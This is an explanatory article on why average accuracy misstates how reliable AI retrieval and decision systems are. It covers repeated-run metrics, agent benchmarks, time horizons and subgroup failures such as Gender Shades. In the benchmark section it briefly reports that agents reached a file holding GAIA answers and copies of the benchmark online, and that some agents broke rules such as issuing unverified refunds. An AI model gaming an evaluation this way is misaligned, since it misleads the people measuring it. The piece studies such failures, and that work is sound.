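# Reliability versus "good enough" average performance in AI retrieval and decision systems

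## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable rather than good enough on average?

Engineers have long studied reliability, which concerns whether a machine, component or program keeps doing its job for as long as people depend on it, under the conditions in which they use it. Developers of artificial intelligence mostly report an average instead, such as the share of test questions a system answered correctly or the share of relevant documents a search found. An average like this (an aggregate metric) is easy to compute and compare, but it leaves out which cases failed, whether they would fail again, and whether the system still performs as it did on the day of the test. Those omissions affect both retrieval systems, which search a collection for items that match a request, and decision systems, which sort cases, score them or act on them.

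### Three systems that score 90%

Suppose three companies each install an assistant that answers staff questions about company rules, and each assistant gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right.

- Fixed always fails on the same 100 questions and always gets the other 900 right.
- Random has a 10% chance of failing on any question, every time anyone asks it.
- Declining scored 95% a year ago and has been getting slightly worse each month.

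Many people who use Fixed will never see an error. If the hundred questions it gets wrong are all about parental leave, most staff will get only correct answers, but anyone expecting a child will get a wrong answer each time they ask about it. Once someone has found the fault, the company can easily work around it by sending parental-leave questions to a person and leaving the rest to the assistant, which will answer them correctly.

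Random offers no such fix, because it can fail on any topic. A person who asks it twenty questions in a week has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9²⁰), with no hint of which one is wrong. Asking the same question again helps. If the failures are independent, both answers will be wrong only 1% of the time, and a disagreement between them is a sign that at least one is wrong.

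Declining is 90% accurate now, but its error rate has doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. If it keeps losing five points a year, its accuracy will be 85% next year and 80% the year after. Staff who learned to trust it at 95% may keep trusting it.

Overall scores from a single test run would not distinguish these three. Comparing the errors from two runs would separate Fixed from Random, because Fixed would miss the same hundred questions both times, while Random would miss about a hundred each time, with only about ten missed in both runs. The company would need scores from two different dates to spot Declining.

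Each case i has its own success probability pᵢ, the share of attempts that would succeed if the case could be repeated indefinitely. Expected accuracy on a test of N cases is the mean of these probabilities, (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N. For Random, every pᵢ is 0.9. For Fixed, pᵢ is 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the mean is also 0.9. For Declining, each pᵢ also depends on the date.

The plain mean also counts every test question once, whereas people ask some questions far more often than others. If wᵢ is the share of real use that falls on case i, the success rate for users is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Np_N. If parental leave accounts for 30% of what staff ask, users of Fixed get right answers only 70% of the time, even though it still scores 90% on its test.

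### Good enough, in Simon's sense

Picking a system on its average can still be sensible. Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of choosing what is good enough, which he named satisficing. As Simon (1978) described it in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, people seldom have all their alternatives in front of them. They have to search, so they form an idea of how good an alternative they ought to find (an aspiration level) and stop at the first one that meets it. To find the best alternative, they would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated to calculate.

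In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) describes a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then count the same. Simon recognized the objection that any rational seller would prefer $25,000. He answered in part that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The aspiration level, which here is the acceptable price, also rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

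A company is satisficing if it wants 90% accuracy, tries assistants one after another and buys the first to reach that score. Whether it buys Fixed, Random or Declining depends on which it tries first. Satisficing is a rule for choosing an option, and meeting the rule is no evidence of how often the chosen option will fail later.

A buyer could, however, write a limit on failure into the aspiration level by using one of the versions of the rule that Simon's 1953 memorandum lists for choices with uncertain outcomes. The strictest version requires every possible outcome to reach some level k. A milder one requires the expected payoff to reach k, and another requires the probability of a payoff below k to stay within a small limit. "Good enough on average" is the expected-payoff version, which sets an acceptable overall level but makes no claim about any particular case, run or later date. Limiting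 the probability of a bad outcome is much closer to what engineers mean by reliability.

### Reliability as engineers define it

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) takes the classical definition of reliability from software and systems engineering. Under this definition, reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure over a specified period and under specified operating conditions. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), has almost the same definition but calls reliability an ability rather than a probability. The period accounts for much of the difference between reliability and accuracy. Random's accuracy is 90% per question, but its reliability over a week of twenty questions, the chance that it answers all of them correctly, is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

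Reliability is narrower than trustworthiness. In *Update Opacity*, both involve correct operation over time, but trustworthiness also includes qualities such as accountability and privacy. A system could be reliable without being trustworthy if it gave correct results for years through a process that nobody could question or appeal.

Definitions of reliability vary between industries, but according to *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) the real difference is in what they mean by "performance". For an ordinary technical product, laws, standards and customers determine what performance is adequate. For an AI system, performance usually means success on a set of tasks, often a published benchmark. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes the intended function of a conventional model as consistent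 and accurate prediction. A model that writes text must also be factual, safe and appropriate to the context. A system that acts on its own must also plan and pursue goals safely in changing surroundings, and failure gets harder to recognise as these requirements accumulate.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use the definition to argue that anyone who calls an AI system reliable must define failure, describe the operating conditions, and provide evidence.

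Their definition of failure covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong results. A privacy breach or an unauthorised action counts as a failure even if the system completes the task, and so does a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning. If the system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a person, that counts as a success. An assistant that answers 90 questions correctly, rightly hands over 8 and gets 2 wrong therefore has an accuracy of 90% but a failure rate of 2%. Someone also has to check whether the handovers are justified, since otherwise an assistant that handed over every question would appear to have no failures.

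Pan and colleagues also describe a failure that can't be attributed to any single part of the system. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. The search, the model and the technician might each pass when checked separately. The error would count as a failure only under a definition that covers the whole chain, from the question to the action.

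The operating conditions are the intended users, the inputs they will send, the tools and data the system relies on, the changes expected during the period, and any hostile use. A score from questions that trained staff typed at a desk is weak evidence of how well the system will work for customers typing on their phones.

In this account, evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and the study of incidents afterwards, and it remains valid only while conditions stay materially the same. After a change to the model, the document collection, a tool or even a prompt, the operator has to retest whatever the change affects. This is awkward for a company whose documents change daily, because somebody has to decide beforehand how much change is material. Without that threshold, either every change would make the evidence out of date or none would.

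Pan and colleagues specify all three parts for self-driving cars tested in California. Failure means a disengagement, or exit from autonomous mode, rather than a crash. The conditions are the state's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019, and the evidence is four companies' records of events and mileage. Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox, 224 to 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles against Waymo's 0.083. As the paper acknowledges, this definition of failure misses cases where a car does something dangerous and nobody takes over. Under the rule on expiry, figures from 2019 don't support claims about the software these companies run now.

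Researchers disagree about whether the classical probability can apply to AI systems that act on their own. Rabanser and colleagues think it cannot, at least for now, because the formula assumes a fixed distribution of tasks, a fixed environment and a single notion of failure, and they see none of these in current agents. They instead measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately. Pan and colleagues would keep the established methods and reinterpret their terms, so that retraining counts as a repair and engineers measure exposure in tool calls or task-hours. Rabanser and colleagues also want the field to formalise failures and conditions eventually, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. A single probability is meaningful for a search tool over a closed archive, where the classical assumptions are nearly true, but for an agent with an open-ended job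 it would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

### What retrieval and decision systems do

Older search engines match words, while many newer ones use embeddings to match meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text or an image, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes the query's embedding and looks for the nearest stored embeddings. Comparing the query with all of a hundred million items takes too long for most uses, so large systems use a vector index, a data structure that quickly finds likely neighbours and usually skips the rest. As a result, it sometimes misses an item that a full comparison would have found.

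Recall@K, the usual measure of those misses, is the share of the K correct items that a search returns. A search that returns nine of the ten items it should have returned for a query has a Recall@10 of 0.9. Developers compute this for many queries and report the mean.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents that a search step has fetched. If the search finds the necessary document for 95% of questions, and the model then uses it correctly 95% of the time, about 90% of the answers are right. This assumes that a missed document always spoils the answer and that the two kinds of error are independent. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without support for independence. They are discussing multi-agent systems, but the warning also applies to RAG, since an oddly worded question may cause both the search and the model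 to fail.

*An AI Odyssey, Part 3*, a post on consultant John D. Cook's blog, describes asking a major shopping site's AI assistant an obscure question about a product. The assistant gave no useful answer, but a plain keyword search of the customer reviews immediately found several credible ones that addressed the question. This is a single anecdote, and the post doesn't indicate how often the assistant fails or whether it searches the reviews at all. It does illustrate how little a good average helps a person with an unusual question. The assistant may serve most shoppers well, and failing on a question that hardly anyone asks would barely lower its average score.

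Decision systems classify, score or act. A spam filter classifies email. A credit model scores applicants by estimating each one's chance of default, and the lender approves everyone whose estimate is below a cut-off. A small error in the estimate makes no difference to most applicants, but it can change the decision for those near the cut-off. Systems that act are usually called agents, though *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". An agent's failure may delete a file or send a payment to the wrong account, and asking again, which was the remedy for Random, does not undo that.

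### Four ways an average can mislead

An average can mislead about any of these systems, because performance can vary across runs, cases, conditions and time. Random may fail tomorrow on a task it completed today. Fixed fails on the same cases each time, so its failures affect the same people. A test with clean questions and working tools may not show how a system performs when users make typing errors and tools time out. Declining gets worse over time, so its average can overstate how well it works now.

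One system can have all four problems, and a test that exposes one may miss the others. Breaking the score down by topic would reveal Fixed's trouble with parental leave, but it wouldn't reveal that Random is erratic, because Random is about equally bad at every topic. Repeating every question ten times in one afternoon would expose Random's erratic answers, but not that Declining was better last year. Each test also needs enough cases to support a claim.

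## How often does the system succeed every time, not just once?

Repeated runs can distinguish Fixed, which always fails on parental leave, from Random, which may fail on anything. Two scores summarise the results. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

### Two scores from the same runs

Both scores follow from pᵢ, the probability that an attempt at task i succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k succeed with probability pᵢᵏ, and all k fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. At least one succeeds unless all fail. Averaging over N tasks gives:

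- pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N
- pass@k = 1 − [(1 − p₁)ᵏ + (1 − p₂)ᵏ + … + (1 − p_N)ᵏ] / N

When k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal ordinary accuracy. For Fixed, both scores stay at 0.90 for any k, because every pᵢ is either 1 or 0, and raising 1 or 0 to a higher power doesn't change it. For Random, pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999.

| | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
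| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| Pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency (explained below) | 1 | 0.64 |

Accuracy alone doesn't determine pass^k. For a system with accuracy a, pass^k can be as low as aᵏ, when every task has the same chance of success, or as high as a, when each task either always succeeds or always fails. At 90% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.90.

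Which score matters depends on whether someone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A programmer with good tests can ask an agent for five versions of a function and keep one that passes. For that programmer, Random is close to perfect, while Fixed is no better with five tries than with one. A customer who asks a chatbot about refunds gets one answer and can't test it. If five customers ask the same question, the company needs all five answers to be right, and pass^5 measures how often that happens.

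A tester has to estimate these scores from a limited number of runs. A good way to estimate pass^k is to calculate the fraction of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler, but it overstates pass^k on average. For example, if four out of five runs succeed and k is 3, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the first method gives an estimate of 0.40. The simpler method gives 0.8³, or about 0.51.

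### Outcome consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses a related score, outcome consistency, which is the mean over tasks of (2pᵢ − 1)², where pᵢ is the probability of success on task i. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score for a task also equals twice the probability that two runs agree, minus 1. Two runs of Random on the same task agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which gives a score of 0.64.

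With only a few runs, this score also comes out too high. Random gets five out of five on 59% of tasks, and each of those tasks looks perfectly consistent. For a task with success probability p and five runs, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5. For Random that is 0.64 + 0.072 = 0.712, where 0.64 is the true score. The error is largest for a system that succeeds half the time, which has a true score of 0 and an expected score of 0.2. A reader can correct the bias in a published five-run average by multiplying it by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

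An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault. Any task whose runs were not unanimous scored zero, so four successes in five counted the same as three in five, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. After four readers independently noticed this, the researchers adopted the present formula. They chose to describe the runs they had observed rather than estimate what further runs would show, so the smaller upward bias remains. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% for their first 14 models, but that was before the correction. The range on the tracker is now 0.55 to 0.87.

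A system that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score can accompany poor performance. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, succeeds 50.3% of the time.

### Everyday tasks, three attempts each

Real agents fall somewhere between Fixed and Random. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks for an AI assistant, such as choosing a restaurant that everyone in a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. The tasks were based on more than 10 million real requests, and each came with realistic files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Each model ran in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions), except one model that ran in only four. Every model made three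 attempts at each task in each harness, at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in all.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average, succeeding in 62.5% of single attempts. The table compares its results over three attempts with those of two imaginary systems that have the same average.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Every task has a 62.5% chance | Every task always passes or always fails |
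|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in three | 75.1% | 94.7% | 62.5% |
| Three successes in three | 48.8% | 24.4% | 62.5% |
| Mixed results | 26.3% | 70.3% | 0% |

If Astra had been equally likely to fail every task, all three attempts would have failed in about 5% of sets. All three failed in 25%, so much of its failure is concentrated in particular tasks. Two attempts from the same set agree whenever all three do, and a third of the time when the results are mixed. From the table, this gives an overall agreement of about 82% and a rough outcome consistency of 0.65, compared with 0.06 if every task had been equally likely to fail.

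Each set of three comes from one task in one harness at one effort level, so the harness or effort level could explain some of the concentration. But Astra's average didn't change much with either. It ranged from 60.1% to 64.3% across effort levels and from 55.4% to 65.3% across harnesses, so differences between tasks probably explain most of the pattern.

Averaged over all 59 pairings of model and harness, a third of the sets had mixed results. Yet Koc and colleagues found that the pass rate over the whole benchmark varied little between a pairing's first, second and third attempts, with a median standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. A company could run the benchmark again, see nearly the same average and conclude that the agent was stable, although many tasks had changed from success to failure and about as many from failure to success.

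The grading explains some of both patterns, because an attempt passes only if the agent meets every criterion on the task's list. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, so the task would look nearly solved to someone who only wanted a restaurant. But only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name the files it had relied on.

Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual criteria, and was wrong more often when it failed an answer than when it passed one. When the researchers had the same 40 submissions graded several times, six passed at least once and failed at least once, so some of the agents' apparent inconsistency comes from the grader.

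### Easy questions

Hard tasks may make any system look erratic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so a model has to succeed on slightly different versions of the same problem as well as on repeated runs.

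The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family. When the score required consistent success across runs and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On average, each failed at least once in about one family in seven. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

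Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text, so a company can't assume that paying for more reasoning will close the gap.

Models would probably score higher on a user's ordinary questions than on this exam, which is closer to a collection of known weak spots. The original question in each family qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. Reviewers also kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. The exam does show that a model can score 97% on a single try and still have a much lower rate of consistent success.

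### Rewording, faults and confidence

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability. The others are robustness (whether performance holds up when conditions change), predictability (whether the agent's confidence predicts its success) and safety (how often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly). The Princeton researchers divided these four dimensions into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

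The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with tasks such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. A program grades each τ-bench attempt by comparing the final database state with the correct one. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

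Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero where a model allowed it. Even then, rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers cause some variation.

The tests of robustness changed one thing at a time:

- For the wording, GPT-4o produced five versions of each instruction in the style of a real user, with typing errors, abbreviations and fragments, but with the meaning intact.
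- For the environment, the researchers renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times.
- For faults, they made calls to tools fail with probability 0.2, mostly as timeouts, server errors and refusals for sending too many requests.

Each robustness score is the accuracy under the change divided by the accuracy without it, capped at 1. To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used a language model to check the record of each run for broken rules, such as issuing a refund without verifying the customer's identity.

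Agents that could often do the tasks still had low outcome consistency. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. These differences matter to auditors, who have to check how an agent reached a result, and to whoever budgets for the computing.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. The formula may also partly explain the result. A weak model that fails nearly every time scores high on consistency, and a model whose accuracy improves from 15% to 50% can score lower than before. The two tracker scores given earlier, 0.80 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.55 at 50.3%, fit that explanation.

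Most agents handled faults and format changes well. Rewording tasks hurt performance more, with scores on the tracker between 0.76 and 0.96. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. This is probably because a customer-service request leads to only a few valid actions however the customer phrases it, whereas a model that reads an open question slightly differently may run a different search.

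The good results on faults should be read with some caution, because the test was milder than a fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would still fail when the result reached the agent. In a task with twenty calls, roughly a third of runs would include at least one such failure.

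The newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. On τ-bench, they also got better at telling which tasks they had failed, but on GAIA this ability stayed the same or got worse.

The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues found a comparable result for newer models. Of 26,151 attempts that met every criterion for correct work, 9.9% failed a safety criterion, although an agent could fail some of those criteria just by leaving something out of its answer.

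The main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost nonexistent on GAIA. But the accuracy and reliability scales are hard to compare. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the weakest agent has a high reliability score, partly because frequent failure can count as consistency, which leaves less room for improvement. The evidence better supports the ranking of the dimensions, with consistency and self-knowledge behind the rest, than the claim that overall reliability has barely improved.

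The study has other limits. It used two benchmarks with one harness each, and a different harness might change the results. Its safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give their best accuracy.

In November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May. The tracker had no scores for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models in ShellBench. The April and May models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Results also vary by benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 79.5% accuracy and 0.84 consistency on one of the two benchmarks, and 62.8% and 0.61 on the other.

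The tracker also records a problem with the accuracy figures. Agents had access to a file on the test machine that contained the answers to GAIA questions, and many went directly to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both for the final version.

### Errors over a long task

An agent may take a hundred steps in a single attempt at a job. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake, and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To finish 90% of such jobs, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

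This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody repairs them, but agents do repair some. An agent that fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step and finishes about 90% of hundred-step jobs.

Mistakes may also share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads the request in 1% of jobs, gets every step wrong in those, and makes no mistakes in the others. Its error rate per step is still 1%, but it finishes 99% of jobs rather than 37%. But an early mistake may also make later ones more likely, as when an agent builds a whole search on a misread question. Estimates for long tasks based on success rates for short ones would then be too high.

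METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures how AI models' success rates change as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given probability. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a human would need.

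The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, reported about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, reported 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos after METR tested it. All of these models are older than the leaders in ShellBench.

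These estimates have become very uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) acknowledged that its collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Without enough failures on long tasks, there is little data to fit the upper end of the curve.

A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, is far shorter at 80% success than at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was a record at the time, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models.

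If errors compounded at a constant rate per minute of work, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the reported figure is less than a third of that. Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than a constant error rate implies and, by the same curve, succeeded more often on very long ones. Task length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because some quick tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the number of steps.

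Marcus objects that a chart built on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. The objection is fair for most jobs people would hand over without checking, and even 80% is a low bar for those. A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether the model solves half the tasks of that length every time or all of them half the time. METR's repeated runs could help settle that, since they can be used to calculate pass^k.

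The curve can't reliably be extended to stricter standards. For Opus 4.5, the curve through the 50% and 80% points would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure reflects the curve's shape far from the data. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more runs on short tasks.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the published horizons overstate what models can do at work, because benchmark tasks are tidy enough for a program to grade. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover research work at one company, but they reflect that company's actual working conditions, which a benchmark only approximates.

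### Would a capable enough system be reliable anyway?

A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Some people conclude that reliability needs no separate attention because it will come as models get better. They are partly right, because at accuracy a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)² and pass^5 is at least a⁵.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 |
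|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Two systems with the same accuracy can behave completely differently if that accuracy is 62.5%, but they can hardly differ on these measures if it is 99.9%. ShellBench provides some evidence for the same view, since Astra's estimated consistency is 0.65 and the average for all the pairings tested is about 0.56. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. If that is right, what people call capability on long tasks is partly reliability.

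*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts that the argument holds for a perfect system, but replies that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Developers also keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so models will tend to still fail on the most interesting tasks. When accuracy is less than perfect, an operator can work around failures like Fixed's but not failures like Random's. Accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee accuracy on reworded requests.

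Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. The bar is so high because even rare failures become likely over many uses. A system that fails at random on one request in a thousand, on average, has only a 37% chance of handling a thousand requests without a failure.

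They also explain how they could be wrong. Reliability may be improving quickly even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy, and a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This expectation is a judgement that their data can't test, because most of the data lie well below 90%.

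The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Greater capability does raise minimum reliability, but the best models on Humanity's First Exam already scored 96% to 98% on single tries and were still inconsistent on about one in seven families of easy questions. For now, operators who want to know how often an agent succeeds on every try have to measure it.

Some users don't want the same result every time. A writing assistant that produced the same story on every request would be useless, and an agent that always followed the same plan might get stuck where a more flexible one would try something else and succeed. The Princeton researchers respond that users can give less weight to any dimension of reliability that conflicts with their purpose, or leave it out.

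Variety conflicts with consistency less than it seems to, because outcome consistency compares whether runs succeed or fail, not how their answers are worded. A brainstorming tool that offered five different lists of ideas, all of them good, would score 1. Variety does lower the scores for following the same path, but someone using the tool to brainstorm can ignore those scores. When results are easy to check, variety is also useful, because an agent that tries a different approach each time is more likely to succeed at least once.

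## Which cases does an overall accuracy figure hide?

Repeating a test can show that a system like Fixed fails on the same cases every time, but not what those cases have in common. To find that out, testers divide the cases into groups and score each group separately. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation, and they call the lowest group score the worst-group accuracy. Fixed has an overall accuracy of 90%, but if it gets every question about parental leave wrong, its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

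A system can fail a small group badly with little effect on its average accuracy, because the group's errors count only in proportion to its size. If group g has share s_g of the cases and error rate e_g, the overall error rate is s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … Suppose a lender's model makes the wrong decision for 45% of recent immigrants, who are 2% of applicants, and for 3% of everyone else. Errors on immigrants add 0.9 percentage points to the overall error rate (2% × 45%), and errors on other applicants add 2.9, so overall accuracy is 96.2%. If the model worked as well for immigrants as for everyone else, accuracy would be 97%, less than a point higher.

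A system with an overall error rate of 3.8% could still get every case wrong in any group that makes up less than 3.8% of cases. Averaging can also hide search queries with poor recall, or a group whose results are getting worse.

### Three face-analysis products

In the best-known disaggregated evaluation, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

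| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces and accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors. Dividing the faces by sex or skin type alone would have understated this group's error rate. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

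The overall figure also depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. If its error rate for each of the four groups had stayed the same, Microsoft's product would have scored 97.8% on IJB-A's mix of people, compared with 93.7% on the parliamentarians.

The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because its portraits were consistent and included many people with lighter and darker skin. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women, so image quality can't be the whole explanation. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either, since face shape and hairstyle may vary with it.

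Similar gaps persisted in later systems for a different task, matching a face to a database. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated the algorithm police were using to search the Police National Database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates, which measure how often a search returns a match for someone who isn't in the database. The rates were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The average for Black people hides a large difference between men, at 0.4%, and women, at 9.9%.

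According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, these rates apply at a lower setting of the system, and the Home Office said it had since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. The vendor told Biometric Update that its newer versions had also greatly reduced the differences (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

### Subtypes that nobody has labelled

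Testers can group cases only by recorded information, and one label may cover several very different conditions. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for important but unrecorded subtypes within a label.

Their main example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the patients whose collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. After the radiologist labelled the test images for drains, the AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

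A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung. The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain, which was visible in 80% of the positive test images, and was much worse at finding patients who still needed one. Those are the patients in danger, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

Reviewing errors in this way works only if the reviewer notices a pattern. Experts can instead list the subtypes in advance and label the test data accordingly. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures, a model that found 98.1% of all fractures found only 90.0% of subtle ones. But labelling is slow, and it can't reveal a subtype that nobody thought to list.

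### Training for the worst group

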